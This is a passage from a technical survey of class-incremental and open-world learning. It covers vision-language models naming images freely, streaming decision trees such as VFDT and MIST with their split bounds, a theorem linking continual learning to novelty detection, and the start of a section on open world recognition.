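Conti and colleagues therefore combined the judge with concept similarity to sort answers into four kinds. For a photograph of a pug, "pug" is correct and specific, "dog" is correct but generic, "pomeranian" is wrong but specific, and "sofa" is simply wrong. Telling the models to be specific mostly produced more wrong answers. Naming the subject, for example by asking for the type of flower, helped more, turning an average of 12.5 per cent of generic answers into specific ones. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the simply wrong answers matched something else in the photograph.

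A list of class names still helps with fine distinctions. On flowers, dishes and pets, the best multimodal model, answering without a list, scored 64 per cent by the judge, whereas CLIP chose the right name from the list 85 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, Kisel and colleagues found that the effect of a list depends on the model. They matched each free answer to the ImageNet class with the nearest text vector. Giving the models the full list of 1,000 names raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.9 to 75.4 per cent but lowered Qwen3-VL's from 68.7 to 63.9. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores probably understate what current models can do, though free answers are still difficult to mark.

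Kisel and colleagues also recorded how often the models gave a name outside the list they were told to choose from. GPT-4o did so for 5.3 per cent of all images and for 16.4 per cent of images that showed no ImageNet class. For Qwen3-VL, the shares were 10.5 and 24.2 per cent. An answer outside the list is therefore only a weak sign of an unlisted class, because GPT-4o still chose a listed name for five out of six images that had no correct name on the list. Matching every answer to the nearest listed name discards even this sign, because it replaces answers such as "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class, with a listed name.

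Free naming also doesn't determine which names refer to the same class. The same fox might be named "fox" on Monday, "red fox" on Tuesday and "wild animal" on Wednesday, and the camera's software would need to group these names into one class. Garosi and colleagues address part of this problem with CIRCLE, a method that uses 16 unlabelled images from the same source. The model first names each image separately. It then renames each image using the other 15 and their current names as context, and repeats this for several rounds. The final set of images and names serves as context for new images and helps the model name them at a suitable level of detail.

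On flowers, dishes and pets, CIRCLE raised the judge's score for Qwen2-VL from 64.0 to 87.3 per cent, and semantic similarity from 39.2 to 61.1. Part of the gain in the judge's score may come from answers that often list several names, which gives the judge more chances to find a correct one. Another version of the method picks its 16 images from a stream of past photographs, so it could run on the camera without anyone announcing new animals. Garosi and colleagues acknowledge that the names can become consistent with one another and still be wrong for the task.

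### Was the class new to the model?

The supposedly new classes in a benchmark may already have been in a vision-language model's pretraining data, as with extractors pretrained on ImageNet. This is more likely for vision-language models, because captions from the internet cover far more classes than ImageNet does.

CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's training photographs, but Radford and colleagues' search for training data included captions about the ImageNet classes on which they later tested it. They searched for captions that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. The list included every entry in WordNet, the database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes.

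The most direct check is to count how often a concept occurs in the pretraining data, but companies often keep that data private. Zhang and colleagues checked indirectly, discarding candidate classes that CLIP and LLMDet already recognised well. They argue that ODinW-13, an older benchmark for detectors, consists mainly of common classes, so a method may score higher on it just by making better use of what the model already knows.

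Their own selection has a similar weakness, since a low score does not prove that a class was missing from the pretraining data. Photographs of okapis captioned "okapi" are easy to find online, and a detector that fails on "Okapia Johnstoni" might succeed with the common name. Some of the rise from 5.9 to 87.9 on animals may therefore come from learning new names for animals the detector could already detect.

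Training on a benchmark can also teach a model the benchmark's mistakes. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, was the most accurate model overall and scored 90.1 per cent on the original labels. On images whose only correct label differs from the original one, it scored 26.8 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 38.3 per cent. No model could have trained on the corrected labels, which were still unpublished, but the photographs had been in circulation for more than a decade.

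## Decision trees that learn from a stream with a growing number of classes

Class means and vision-language models depend on a pretrained network for their features. Such a network is usually not available for tables of measurements, such as sensor readings or bank records, so people often use decision trees instead. A decision tree passes each item through a series of simple tests to an end point, called a leaf, which predicts the item's class. Trees that learn from a stream have no output layer to extend when a new class appears, but the number of classes can still matter because the statistical rule for when to add a test depends on it.

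### How a streaming tree grows

*Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000) introduced VFDT (Very Fast Decision Tree), which reads each example once and keeps only counts.

1. The tree starts as a single leaf, and each labelled example travels through the existing tests to a leaf.
2. The leaf counts how often each value of each feature occurs with each class.
3. From these counts, the method calculates how well each possible test would separate the classes, and finds the best two.
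4. If the best test leads the second-best by more than a confidence radius, the leaf becomes a test with new, empty leaves below it. Otherwise it goes on collecting examples.

VFDT does not go back on a split, so the radius has to make it unlikely that the lead is due to chance.

The usual measure of a test is its information gain. It starts from the entropy of a leaf, H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share of class c. Entropy is zero when all examples belong to one class and largest when all classes are equally common. If a test divides the n examples S at a leaf into groups Sᵢ of size nᵢ, its gain is

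Gain = H(S) − Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) H(Sᵢ)

Suppose the garden camera also records ten measurements of each animal, and a leaf holds 50 cats and 50 dogs, with an entropy of 1 bit. A test of shoulder height sends 40 cats and 10 dogs one way and 10 cats and 40 dogs the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits. A test of the hour of day sends 30 cats and 20 dogs one way and 20 cats and 30 dogs the other, for a gain of 0.03 bits, which is 0.25 bits less than the gain from shoulder height.

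With K classes and an accepted error probability of δ, the radius is

ε = log₂(K) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The factor log₂(K) is the largest possible information gain, since K equally common classes have an entropy of log₂(K) and a perfect test with enough branches would reduce it to zero. With two classes, 100 examples and δ = 10⁻⁷, the radius is 0.28. This is slightly more than the lead, so the leaf does not split yet. If the proportions stay the same, it splits after about 130 examples in total.

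### The number of classes in the radius

Solving the formula for n gives the number of examples a leaf needs to reach a given radius:

n = (log₂ K)² · ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a radius of 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁷, two classes need about 3,200 examples and 100 classes about 142,000.

A designer who doesn't know K has no good value to put in the formula. If K is the number of classes seen so far, the first labelled fox raises the requirement from 3,200 examples to 8,100, and a leaf that was almost ready to split needs thousands more. Setting K to 1,000 from the start raises the requirement to 320,000 when the camera has photographed only cats and dogs. Leaving K at 2 lets the tree split on less evidence than the formula requires, and those splits are permanent.

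VFDT also has a tie rule, which lets a leaf split on its best test once the radius falls below a set value, however small that test's lead. With that value at 0.05, the figures above show how long a leaf waits when two tests are about equally good. How fast the tree grows then depends on K, even where the choice between tests hardly matters.

### Doubts about the guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality, from which the radius comes, applies to averages of independent numbers. Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues, in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound*, point out that information gain is not such an average. They turn to McDiarmid's inequality, which works for any quantity as long as one knows how much a single example can change it. For information gain, they prove that the log₂(K) in the radius can be replaced by

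6(K log₂(en) + log₂(2n)) + 2 log₂(K)

In the paper's example, with three classes, 500,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this radius is 0.85 bits, more than half the largest possible gain and about 300 times the Hoeffding radius. It also grows almost in proportion to the number of classes, K, so the number of examples needed grows roughly with K².

De Rosa (2016), in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data*, adds that the lead should exceed twice the radius, because the sample may overestimate the best test and underestimate the second-best. This change alone quadruples the number of examples required, to about 569,000 for 100 classes. The trees still work in practice. Jaworski, Duda and Rutkowski (2017), in *New splitting criteria for decision trees in stationary data streams*, call them an effective tool but "a purely heuristic procedure". VFDT's dependence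 on K is therefore part of a heuristic, and a different heuristic might not depend on K.

### MIST's radius

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MIST*, designed a streaming tree for class-incremental learning. It replaces entropy with Gini impurity,

G = 1 − Σ p_c²

which is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the leaf, with replacement, belong to different classes. It stays below 1 for any number of classes. The Gini gain of a test is the impurity of the leaf minus the weighted average impurity of the two groups it creates.

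Replacing one of a leaf's n examples changes the leaf's impurity by at most 2/n. If the new example goes to the same group as the old one, the impurity of that group, which has n_L examples, changes by at most 2/n_L. The group's weight is n_L/n, so this adds at most another 2/n, and the gain changes by at most 4/n. Pham and colleagues show that the change is smaller when the new example goes to the other group, and that no bound below 4/n holds in general.

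McDiarmid's inequality then limits the probability that a measured gain is off by η or more to 2·exp(−nη²/8). With d features and m possible thresholds for each, the tree has dm tests to consider, and the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most dm times as large. Setting the total equal to δ gives η = √(8 ln(2dm/δ)/n). The method doubles this for the reason De Rosa gives, which produces the radius

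ε = √(32 ln(2dm/δ) / n)

The number of classes affects the required number of examples only through m, which is at most the number of classes at the leaf minus one. With ten features and δ = 10⁻⁷, going from 2 to 100 classes at a leaf multiplies the required number of examples by only 1.24. With MIST's default δ of 0.10, the factor is about 1.87. Under VFDT's formula, it is 44.

The constant is large, however. Under MIST's formula, a radius of 0.05 takes about 245,000 examples for two classes and 303,000 for 100. In the cats and dogs example, shoulder height has a Gini gain of 0.18 and the hour of day 0.02. MIST's formula requires about 24,000 examples to accept that lead of 0.16 at δ = 10⁻⁷, where VFDT's required 130. Rutkowski and colleagues had already derived a Gini radius that doesn't depend on K, 8√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which equals √(32 ln(1/δ)/n). MIST's version has the same constant, but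 its logarithm is larger because it allows for all the candidate tests at once.

### Two gains on different scales

A radius of 0.05 means different things for the two measures because Gini gains shrink as the number of classes grows. Suppose there are K equally common classes, the best test sends half of them each way without error, and the second-best test separates nothing. The best test's information gain is 1 bit whatever K is, but its Gini gain is only 1/K, the maximum for any two-way test. The table shows how many examples each formula requires in this case, with ten features and δ = 10⁻⁷.

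| Classes at the leaf | Lead in information gain | Examples under VFDT's formula | Lead in Gini gain | Examples under MIST's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | about 8 | 0.50 | about 2,400 |
| 100 | 1 bit | about 360 | 0.01 | about 7.6 million |

Measured this way, MIST's requirement grows about 3,100-fold, far more than VFDT's. MIST's radius hardly depends on the number of classes, but the lead that must exceed the radius does depend on it.

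Pham and colleagues also argue that a Hoeffding radius for information gain must grow with K, but this isn't true of two-way tests. The largest possible gain grows with K when a test has many branches, whereas a test with only two outcomes can't gain more than one bit. For two-way tests, one could therefore replace log₂(K) with 1, which would remove K from the radius, although the objection of Rutkowski and colleagues would still apply.

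### What a leaf passes on

A decision tree can forget old classes even though its tests stay in place when new ones arrive. Suppose that in a class-incremental stream, cats and dogs stop arriving once foxes begin. If a leaf splits during the fox period, its new leaves start empty and receive only foxes.

MIST therefore passes the statistics of a leaf on to its children. For every class and feature, the leaf stores the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. When a test splits a feature at a threshold, each child gets the part of the curve on its side. Suppose a leaf has received 1,000 cats with a mean shoulder height of 25 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the test splits at 30 cm. About 84 per cent of the curve lies below the threshold, with a mean of 23.6 cm, and the rest has a mean of 32.6 cm. MIST multiplies inherited counts by 0.6 so new data can correct them more easily,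 which leaves about 505 cats in one child and 95 in the other. Both children inherit the curves for the other features unchanged, because MIST assumes that features vary independently within a class.

Pham and colleagues measured accuracy on six streams just before and after each split, using test examples from all classes seen so far. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points with inheritance, but fell from between 84 and 100 per cent to between 0 and 29 per cent without it.

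MIST also keeps a quantile sketch for each class and feature at a leaf, a small summary of the values seen so far that lets it estimate the median or any other quantile without storing the data. It uses the midpoints between neighbouring class medians as candidate thresholds. One version of the method, MIST-G, classifies with the bell curves. The other, MIST-K, classifies with the sketches, which can also describe a class with two separate clusters. In MIST-K, the sketches start empty after a split, so the new leaves inherit only the class counts.

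### Accuracy on ten tables

The main comparison covers two artificial datasets and eight real ones. The real ones include Letter (measurements of printed capitals), Pendigits (digits written with a pen on a tablet), HAR (human activities recorded by phone sensors) and split MNIST reduced to 50 numbers per image. The table gives averages over all ten datasets. Forgetting is the average loss of accuracy on earlier classes, in percentage points.

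| Method | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis, one covariance per class | 88.63 | 3.97 |
| MIST-K | 83.23 | 7.14 |
| MIST-G | 82.25 | 5.30 |
| Tree with the Gini radius of Rutkowski and colleagues | 79.95 | 9.45 |
| Nearest class mean | 78.45 | 9.12 |
| VFDT | 63.97 | 35.54 |

MIST is much better than VFDT, but streaming discriminant analysis, which doesn't use a tree, is more accurate than either version and forgets less.

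The new radius does not explain MIST's lead over VFDT. When Pham and colleagues put a Hoeffding rule into MIST-G and kept everything else, accuracy rose slightly, from 82.25 to 83.09 per cent. Removing inheritance lowered accuracy to 74.39 per cent, and predicting each leaf's most common class instead of using the bell curves lowered it to 23.06 per cent. Pham and colleagues value the strict radius mainly because it keeps the tree small. The experiments also provide little evidence about the log₂(K) problem, because the VFDT in the comparison split on the Gini index too.

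MIST's trees often consist of a single leaf. On Letter, MIST-G never split. Pham and colleagues attribute this to a lack of sufficiently informative tests, but once all the letters had arrived, the formula would have blocked even an ideal test. With 26 equally common classes, the lead cannot exceed 1/26. Even with that lead, a leaf at MIST's default settings would need about 194,000 examples to split, and the whole dataset has only 20,000. In a further test on 19 real streams, MIST-K kept a single leaf on 15 of them. A single leaf only summarizes each feature for each class, much like the class means described earlier. Compared with the better of two forms of discriminant analysis, MIST-K won on 4 streams, tied on 5 and lost on 10.

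The clearest evidence for MIST-K comes from an artificial stream in which four classes occupy different sectors of a ring and so have about the same mean and covariance. MIST-K reached 43.6 per cent, while discriminant analysis with one covariance per class reached 23.5 per cent, about the level of chance. On another artificial stream, the four classes differed only in how pairs of features varied together. Discriminant analysis reached 71.7 per cent on that stream and MIST-K reached 24.5 per cent, because MIST-K's leaves treat the features one at a time.

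### New classes mistaken for drift

Many stream learners also contain a drift detector, which looks for changes in the data. Cossu and colleagues distinguish real drift, in which the correct answer for an old kind of item changes, from virtual drift, in which new kinds of items appear and the old answers stay correct. By their definition, virtual drift can include new labels, so the arrival of foxes would be virtual drift. Stream learners often discard old knowledge after either kind of drift, because they are designed to be accurate on current data.

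The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree (HAT) monitors its recent errors with a detector called ADWIN at each node. If a tree trained on cats and dogs starts receiving foxes, it misclassifies all of them at first, and its error rate jumps. ADWIN cannot distinguish this jump from one caused by a change in what counts as a dog. The tree then discards the statistics of the affected part, including those for cats and dogs, and cannot relearn them because no more cats or dogs will arrive.

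Pham and colleagues switched off these resets in HAT and EFDT, a tree that re-evaluates its earlier splits. The table shows final accuracy in per cent with and without resets.

| Dataset | HAT, resets on | HAT, resets off | EFDT, resets on | EFDT, resets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendigits | 25.0 | 61.4 | 19.6 | 27.2 |
| Split MNIST | 17.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Letter | 10.7 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
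| Covertype | 16.8 | 26.2 | 16.7 | 27.7 |
| HAR | 23.1 | 30.7 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Shuttle | 20.7 | 22.0 | 25.3 | 14.3 |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but resets were only part of the problem. Even without them, HAT averaged 43.7 per cent over all ten datasets and EFDT 34.1, both well below VFDT. On ordinary streams, by contrast, Manapragada (2018) found that EFDT made fewer errors than VFDT on most benchmarks. A tree that splits eagerly adapts faster when all classes keep arriving, but once old classes have stopped, every split that starts with empty leaves permanently loses some of what the tree had learned.

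Switching the detector off leaves a tree unprotected against real drift. Because the stream is labelled, it seems possible to keep the detector on but have it ignore errors on the first examples of a new label, while still reacting when errors on earlier classes, such as cats and dogs, increase.

### The four assumptions

VFDT with information gain needs a value for the number of classes. MIST needs only the number of classes that have reached a leaf so far, which it can count itself, but it splits less often as that number grows. Neither method needs a signal when new classes arrive, because both update after every example and ignore the boundaries between groups of classes.

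Both methods need a label for every training example. They also keep the closed-world assumption, since every leaf predicts a class already seen in training. The forests of random trees in a later section drop that assumption by using the shape of the tree to detect items unlike any seen before.

Domingos and Hulten's statistical argument assumes that the stream's distribution does not change, and they advise putting stored examples in random order first. A class-incremental stream violates this assumption by design. MIST's inequality requires independent examples but not identically distributed ones, so it can still apply to the examples a leaf has already received. It gives no assurance about later classes. For example, before any foxes arrive, the tree may choose a test that separates cats from dogs well but is useless for telling foxes from dogs.

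## A theorem that ties class-incremental learning to novelty detection

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* that adding classes without forgetting old ones is connected to noticing that an item belongs to no known class. Most research treats these as separate problems. A class-incremental classifier has to work out, at least implicitly, which group of classes an image comes from, and it can do this well only if it can tell, for each group, which images come from outside that group. The proofs are a few lines long each. The result is narrower than the word "novelty" suggests, because the images from outside a group come from other groups that the classifier has also learned.

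### Splitting a class probability in two

Suppose the garden camera learns cats and dogs as group 1, then foxes and badgers as group 2. If class j belongs to group k, the probability that the classifier gives to the class is

P(class j) = P(group k) × P(class j | group k)

A task-incremental learner needs only the second factor, because it receives the group along with the photograph. If a fox photograph has a 0.7 probability of belonging to group 2, and "fox" has a 0.9 probability within that group, the fox class gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

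The usual training loss, −log p for the correct class, turns the product into a sum. For the fox, the group contributes 0.357 and the class within the group 0.105, for a total of 0.462. So if the loss is at most δ for the group and at most ε within it, the full loss is at most δ + ε, which is the first theorem of Kim and colleagues.

Larue decomposed accuracy in the same way to trace ProNC's errors to confusions between groups. The decomposition also fits the results of elastic weight consolidation on split MNIST, where the method chose well within a given pair of digits but usually chose the wrong pair.

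### One detector per group

Now suppose each group k has its own novelty detector, which outputs a probability qₖ that the image belongs to that group. Each detector scores the image separately, so the probabilities need not sum to one. The loss of detector k is −log qₖ if the image belongs to group k and −log(1 − qₖ) otherwise.

A good group predictor provides good detectors if we use P(group k) as qₖ. If the group loss on an image is δ, the detector for the right group has the same loss. For a wrong group k, 1 − qₖ is the total probability of the other groups. These include the right group, so 1 − qₖ is at least the right group's probability, and the detector's loss is at most δ.

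Good detectors also provide a group predictor, if one divides each output by the total:

P(group k) = qₖ / Σᵢ qᵢ

Suppose detector k has a loss of at most δₖ. The detector of the right group, r, then outputs at least e^(−δ_r), and each of the others outputs at most 1 − e^(−δₖ). Inserting these values gives

group loss ≤ log(1 + e^(δ_r) Σₖ (1 − e^(−δₖ))) ≤ e^(δ_r) Σₖ (1 − e^(−δₖ))

where the last step uses the fact that log(1 + u) never exceeds u. Adding the within-group loss ε gives a bound for the whole classifier.

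The last theorem is the converse. If a class-incremental classifier has a loss of η on an image, then a group predictor, a within-group predictor and a detector for every group all exist with losses of at most η. The group predictor adds up the class probabilities in each group. In the example, 0.63 for "fox" and 0.07 for "badger" give group 2 a probability of 0.7. Dividing 0.63 by 0.7 gives the within-group probability of "fox", 0.9. Neither result can be less than 0.63. The detectors then follow from the group predictor as before. The theorem holds even if the designer never builds a detector, because one can be derived from the classifier's outputs.

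### Ten groups and a hundred

If all T detectors have the same loss δ, the bound simplifies to T(e^δ − 1). The table also gives the lowest probability the right group can receive.

| Groups | Loss of each detector | Bound on the group loss | Lowest probability of the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 91% |

In the second row, the right detector outputs 99 per cent and each of the 99 wrong ones outputs up to 1 per cent, so the wrong outputs can add up to as much as the right one. The guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows, unless the detectors improve roughly in proportion.

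A weaker bound on the loss doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. In the second row, no wrong group gets more than about 0.5 per cent, so the classifier still chooses the right one. As long as every detector's loss on an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the right detector outputs more than one half and all the others less, however many there are. Mistakes can occur when some detector is badly wrong about an image, which is more likely with more detectors. If each detector independently accepted one in a hundred images from other groups, the share of images that no wrong detector accepts would be 91 per cent with 10 groups, but only 37 per cent with 100.

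The bound depends on the number of groups, not the number of classes. A hundred classes need ten detectors if they arrive ten at a time and a hundred if they arrive one at a time. When a group has only one class, there is nothing to choose between, so the within-group loss is zero and the whole problem is detection. This is the case for a camera that adds foxes, then badgers, then hedgehogs.

### Classifiers built from detectors

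Kim and colleagues applied the theorem to two task-incremental methods, HAT and SupSup, which forget almost nothing within groups. They replaced each group's ordinary classifier with one that also detects inputs from outside the group. HAT learns which network units to use for each group and blocks later changes to the weights between them. SupSup leaves the network's initial weights unchanged and learns which of them to use for each group.

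They compared two detectors. ODIN needs no further training. It adjusts the softmax and slightly alters the image at test time. CSI trains on each image in four rotations, treating the rotated versions as additional classes. It also trains the features so that images of the same class are close together and images of different classes are far apart. To classify an image, the combined method runs it through each group's part of the network and picks the class with the highest score overall.

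The table shows HAT's results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. "Detection" is the chance that a group's detector scores an image from that group higher than an image from another group. The last column gives the best result among the existing methods compared. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Detection, ODIN | Accuracy, ODIN | Detection, CSI | Accuracy, CSI | Best existing method |
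|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 groups | 82.5 | 62.6 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 groups | 77.8 | 41.2 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 75.4 | 25.8 | 86.5 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 groups | 72.3 | 38.6 | 76.5 | 45.7 | 41.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 groups | 71.8 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 47.1 | 36.5 |

HAT with CSI stored no images, while the replay methods in the comparison stored 200 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the other datasets. On split MNIST, HAT with CSI scored 94.4 per cent, slightly below iCaRL's 96.0, and SupSup with CSI scored only 80.7.

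CSI also improves the choice within groups, so better detection doesn't explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-100 in ten groups, HAT's within-group accuracy rose from 84.0 to 92.0 per cent with CSI. Dividing overall accuracy by these figures suggests that the share of images assigned to the right group rose from about 49 to 69 per cent, which would account for most of the gain. The gain might also come from CSI training on many more variations of each image, but when Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) gave the same variations to three strong competitors in *Open-World Continual Learning*, an extension of the earlier study, all three got worse. The average accuracy of DER++, a replay method, fell from 46.5 to 18.4 per cent.

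The extension also applied ODIN to 13 existing methods. On CIFAR-100 split into ten groups, detection and accuracy rose or fell together for 12 of the methods. On CIFAR-10, they moved in opposite directions for four methods. With the replay method HAL, detection fell from 86.2 to 76.3 per cent while accuracy rose from 32.8 to 44.8 per cent.

Such exceptions do not contradict the theorem, which concerns losses. The detection measure shows only how well each detector ranks images, but choosing a group requires comparing the outputs of different detectors. If one detector's scores were all ten points higher, its ranking would stay the same, but its group would be chosen almost every time. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled each group's scores using a few stored images. This raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 45.7 to 51.7 per cent on Tiny ImageNet split into five groups.

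### Comparing a group with its rivals

Other methods store old images and use them as examples of what lies outside a group. In MORE, a 2022 method that the extension also tests, each group has an extra "other" output trained on stored images from the other groups. The detector for cats and dogs is first trained before any foxes are available, so MORE can update it once fox images arrive. ROW, from Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, uses separate outputs to choose the group and the class within it. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose the group whose "unknown" output is lowest. Their method needs only about 15,000 trainable weights per group, but they warn that similar groups may be hard to tell apart.

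An ordinary novelty detector asks how typical an image is of its own group. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that this wastes information, because a class-incremental learner also knows something about the alternatives. Let p(x) be the density of group k at a point x in feature space, and p′(x) the density of all the other learned groups together. Their method, TPL, is based on the ratio

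p(x) / p′(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio detects at least as many outsiders as any other test that wrongly rejects the same share of the group's own images.

They illustrate the difference with two bell curves centred on 0, a wide one for the group (standard deviation 1) and a narrow one for its rivals (standard deviation 0.1). The point 0 is more typical of the group than 1 is, but 1 is much more likely to belong to the group, because the rivals are ten times as dense as the group at 0 and almost absent at 1.

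TPL does not calculate the two densities exactly.

1. It measures how close the image lies to the nearest class mean of the group, relative to the spread of the features.
2. It measures the distance from the image to its nearest neighbours among the stored images of other groups. A large distance counts in the group's favour.
3. It combines the result with the highest class score in the group.
4. A softmax over all groups turns these scores into group probabilities, which it multiplies by the within-group probabilities.

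Lin and colleagues tested TPL on the five benchmarks in the table above, both without pretraining and with a network pretrained on ImageNet classes that do not overlap with the benchmarks' classes. The table gives average final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 66.9 | 46.5 |
| DER, which adds network parts | 69.8 | 54.2 |
| MORE | 71.6 | 51.2 |
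| ROW | 73.7 | 53.1 |
| TPL | 76.2 | 57.5 |
| Training on all classes at once | 81.3 | – |

With pretraining, all three detection-based methods beat DER, but without it only TPL does. Lin and colleagues started from HAT, which had an accuracy of about 63 per cent. Using the likelihood ratio alone raised this to 71.3 per cent, and using the highest class score alone raised it to 68.7 per cent. They also combined HAT with 20 different detectors and found a linear relationship between detection performance and class-incremental accuracy, while accuracy within groups hardly changed. This is better evidence for the theorem than the comparison of ODIN with CSI, because the detectors differed mainly in how well they chose the group.

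### What the proofs take for granted

The theorem describes a trained classifier. It sets no limit on forgetting, which appears as a larger loss in some of the detectors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theory shows what a good classifier must achieve but not how to achieve it. Because the theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, it also covers streams without clear boundaries between groups. For example, if photographs of dogs reappear among those of foxes, they count as late training data for group 1.

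The methods have stricter requirements. HAT needs a signal when a new group begins so that it can protect the old ones, and every method here learns from labelled images. None of them needs the final number of groups in advance, although HAT can run out of free units.

The proofs also assume that no image belongs to two classes. Suppose one group contains "dog" and a later one contains "pug". Both detectors should give a photograph of a pug a probability of 1. Dividing each probability by their total then gives each group one half, which produces a loss of 0.69 even though neither detector has made a mistake. Real labels do overlap, as in the relabelled ImageNet photographs from an earlier section. Kim and colleagues note that whether to label an animal "dog" or name its breed depends on the application.

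### Animals that belong to no group

The extension distinguishes closed-world detection, where every outsider belongs to another learned group, from open-world detection, where an outsider can be anything. Standard class-incremental learning requires only closed-world detection, which does not guarantee open-world detection.

To allow for unknown items, the extension adds one more outcome. If u is the product of all the terms 1 − qₖ, then

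P(unknown) = u / (Σₖ qₖ + u)

Suppose a hedgehog walks past the camera, and the detectors output 0.3 for cats and dogs and 0.2 for foxes and badgers. Then u = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and "unknown" gets 0.56/1.06, or 53 per cent.

The detectors in an ordinary class-incremental classifier cannot produce this result. Its group probabilities sum to one for every image, including one of a hedgehog. Under that constraint u is at most 1/e, about 0.37, so the probability of "unknown" never exceeds 27 per cent. If the classifier is confident that the hedgehog is a badger, that probability is close to zero. A camera could therefore satisfy every theorem of the 2022 paper perfectly on its four animals and still misclassify every hedgehog.

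The extension proves a bound for unknown items too:

loss ≤ e^(Σₖ δₖ) · Σₖ (1 − e^(−δₖ))

With a detector loss of 0.01, this bound is 0.11 for 10 groups and 2.7 for 100, so it grows faster than the bound for known items. It also assumes that every detector has a low loss on the unknown item, but the designer wants to know whether that is true.

Kim and colleagues tested this directly in the extension. After each group, they measured the chance that an image of a learned class gets a higher score than one of a class still to come. All methods used the same pretrained network, and the table gives averages over the five benchmarks, in per cent.

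| Method | Final accuracy on learned classes | Detection of later classes |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| DER++ | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| iCaRL | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| HAT | 62.7 | 80.5 |
| MUC, a method that limits weight changes | 58.8 | 81.0 |

MORE ranks first in both accuracy and detection, but the order of the other methods is almost reversed. MUC is 7 points less accurate than iCaRL but 5 points better at detecting later classes. MORE's lead over HAT shrinks from 9 points in accuracy to less than 2 in detection. Learning known classes well evidently gives a method only limited ability to detect unknown ones. TPL's main advantage doesn't carry over either, because nobody can store examples of animals the camera has never photographed.

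Detection has remained difficult in later work. Im, Lim and Kim (2026), in *MAND*, studied the recognition of everyday activities from a wearable camera and motion sensors, adding new activities eight, four or two at a time. Their method had an 89.4 per cent chance of ranking a known activity above an unknown one when they added eight at a time, and an 86.0 per cent chance when they added two. With a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known activities, it also accepted 45 per cent of unknown ones with eight at a time and 55 per cent with two. The decline fits the pattern of the bound, although greater forgetting over the extra training rounds could also have caused it.

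### Whether novelty detection can be learned at all

Learning theory calls a problem learnable if some algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible result, given enough training examples. This is hard in novelty detection because the training examples include none from the unknown classes. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derived a condition that must hold for novelty detection to be learnable. They used it to prove several impossibility theorems, each ruling out learning in a particular kind of situation. They also note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and give theoretical support for several existing detection methods.

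These results limit a stronger claim about class-incremental learning. In their study of learnability, Kim and colleagues state that class-incremental learning is learnable, but their proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that nothing learned about earlier groups is lost, which methods such as HAT nearly achieve. The second is that novelty detection is learnable, for which they cite a paper by Fang and colleagues. They later mention that this holds under a "compatibility condition", so their own result is also conditional.

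Their argument does explain why detection is needed. They prove that a learner can master every group separately and still fail on all the groups together, because its training never compares one group with another. If it can also reject inputs from outside each group, its success on the separate groups carries over to all of them together, though with a larger error bound. When all groups are equally common, the bound is multiplied by the number of groups, much as in the 2022 theorem. Unlike that theorem, the proof requires groups that arrive with clear boundaries.

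Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish between uniform learnability, where one number of training examples must be enough for every case, and non-uniform learnability, where the number may differ from case to case. Under the weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. However, a non-uniform guarantee is less useful to the maker of the garden camera, because the number of cat and dog photographs needed may depend on facts about the animals that the maker does not know in advance.

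## Rejecting unknown items and asking people for labels

A classifier that labels a photograph of a fox "unknown" still cannot recognise foxes. Someone has to look at the rejected photographs, name the animal and add it to the classifier. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) treated rejecting unknown items, labelling them and adding new classes as a single problem, called open world recognition. Earlier work on rejecting unknown items, known as open set recognition, did not add new classes.

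### The cycle

A solution to open world recognition has three parts:

1. A recogniser with a novelty detector. One function per known class scores how well an item fits that class. The detector looks at all the scores and decides whether the item belongs to any known class. If it does, the answer is the class with the highest score. If not, the answer is 0, a label reserved for "unknown".
2. A labelling process, which gives every rejected item its true class. If this turns up m new classes, the label set grows by m.
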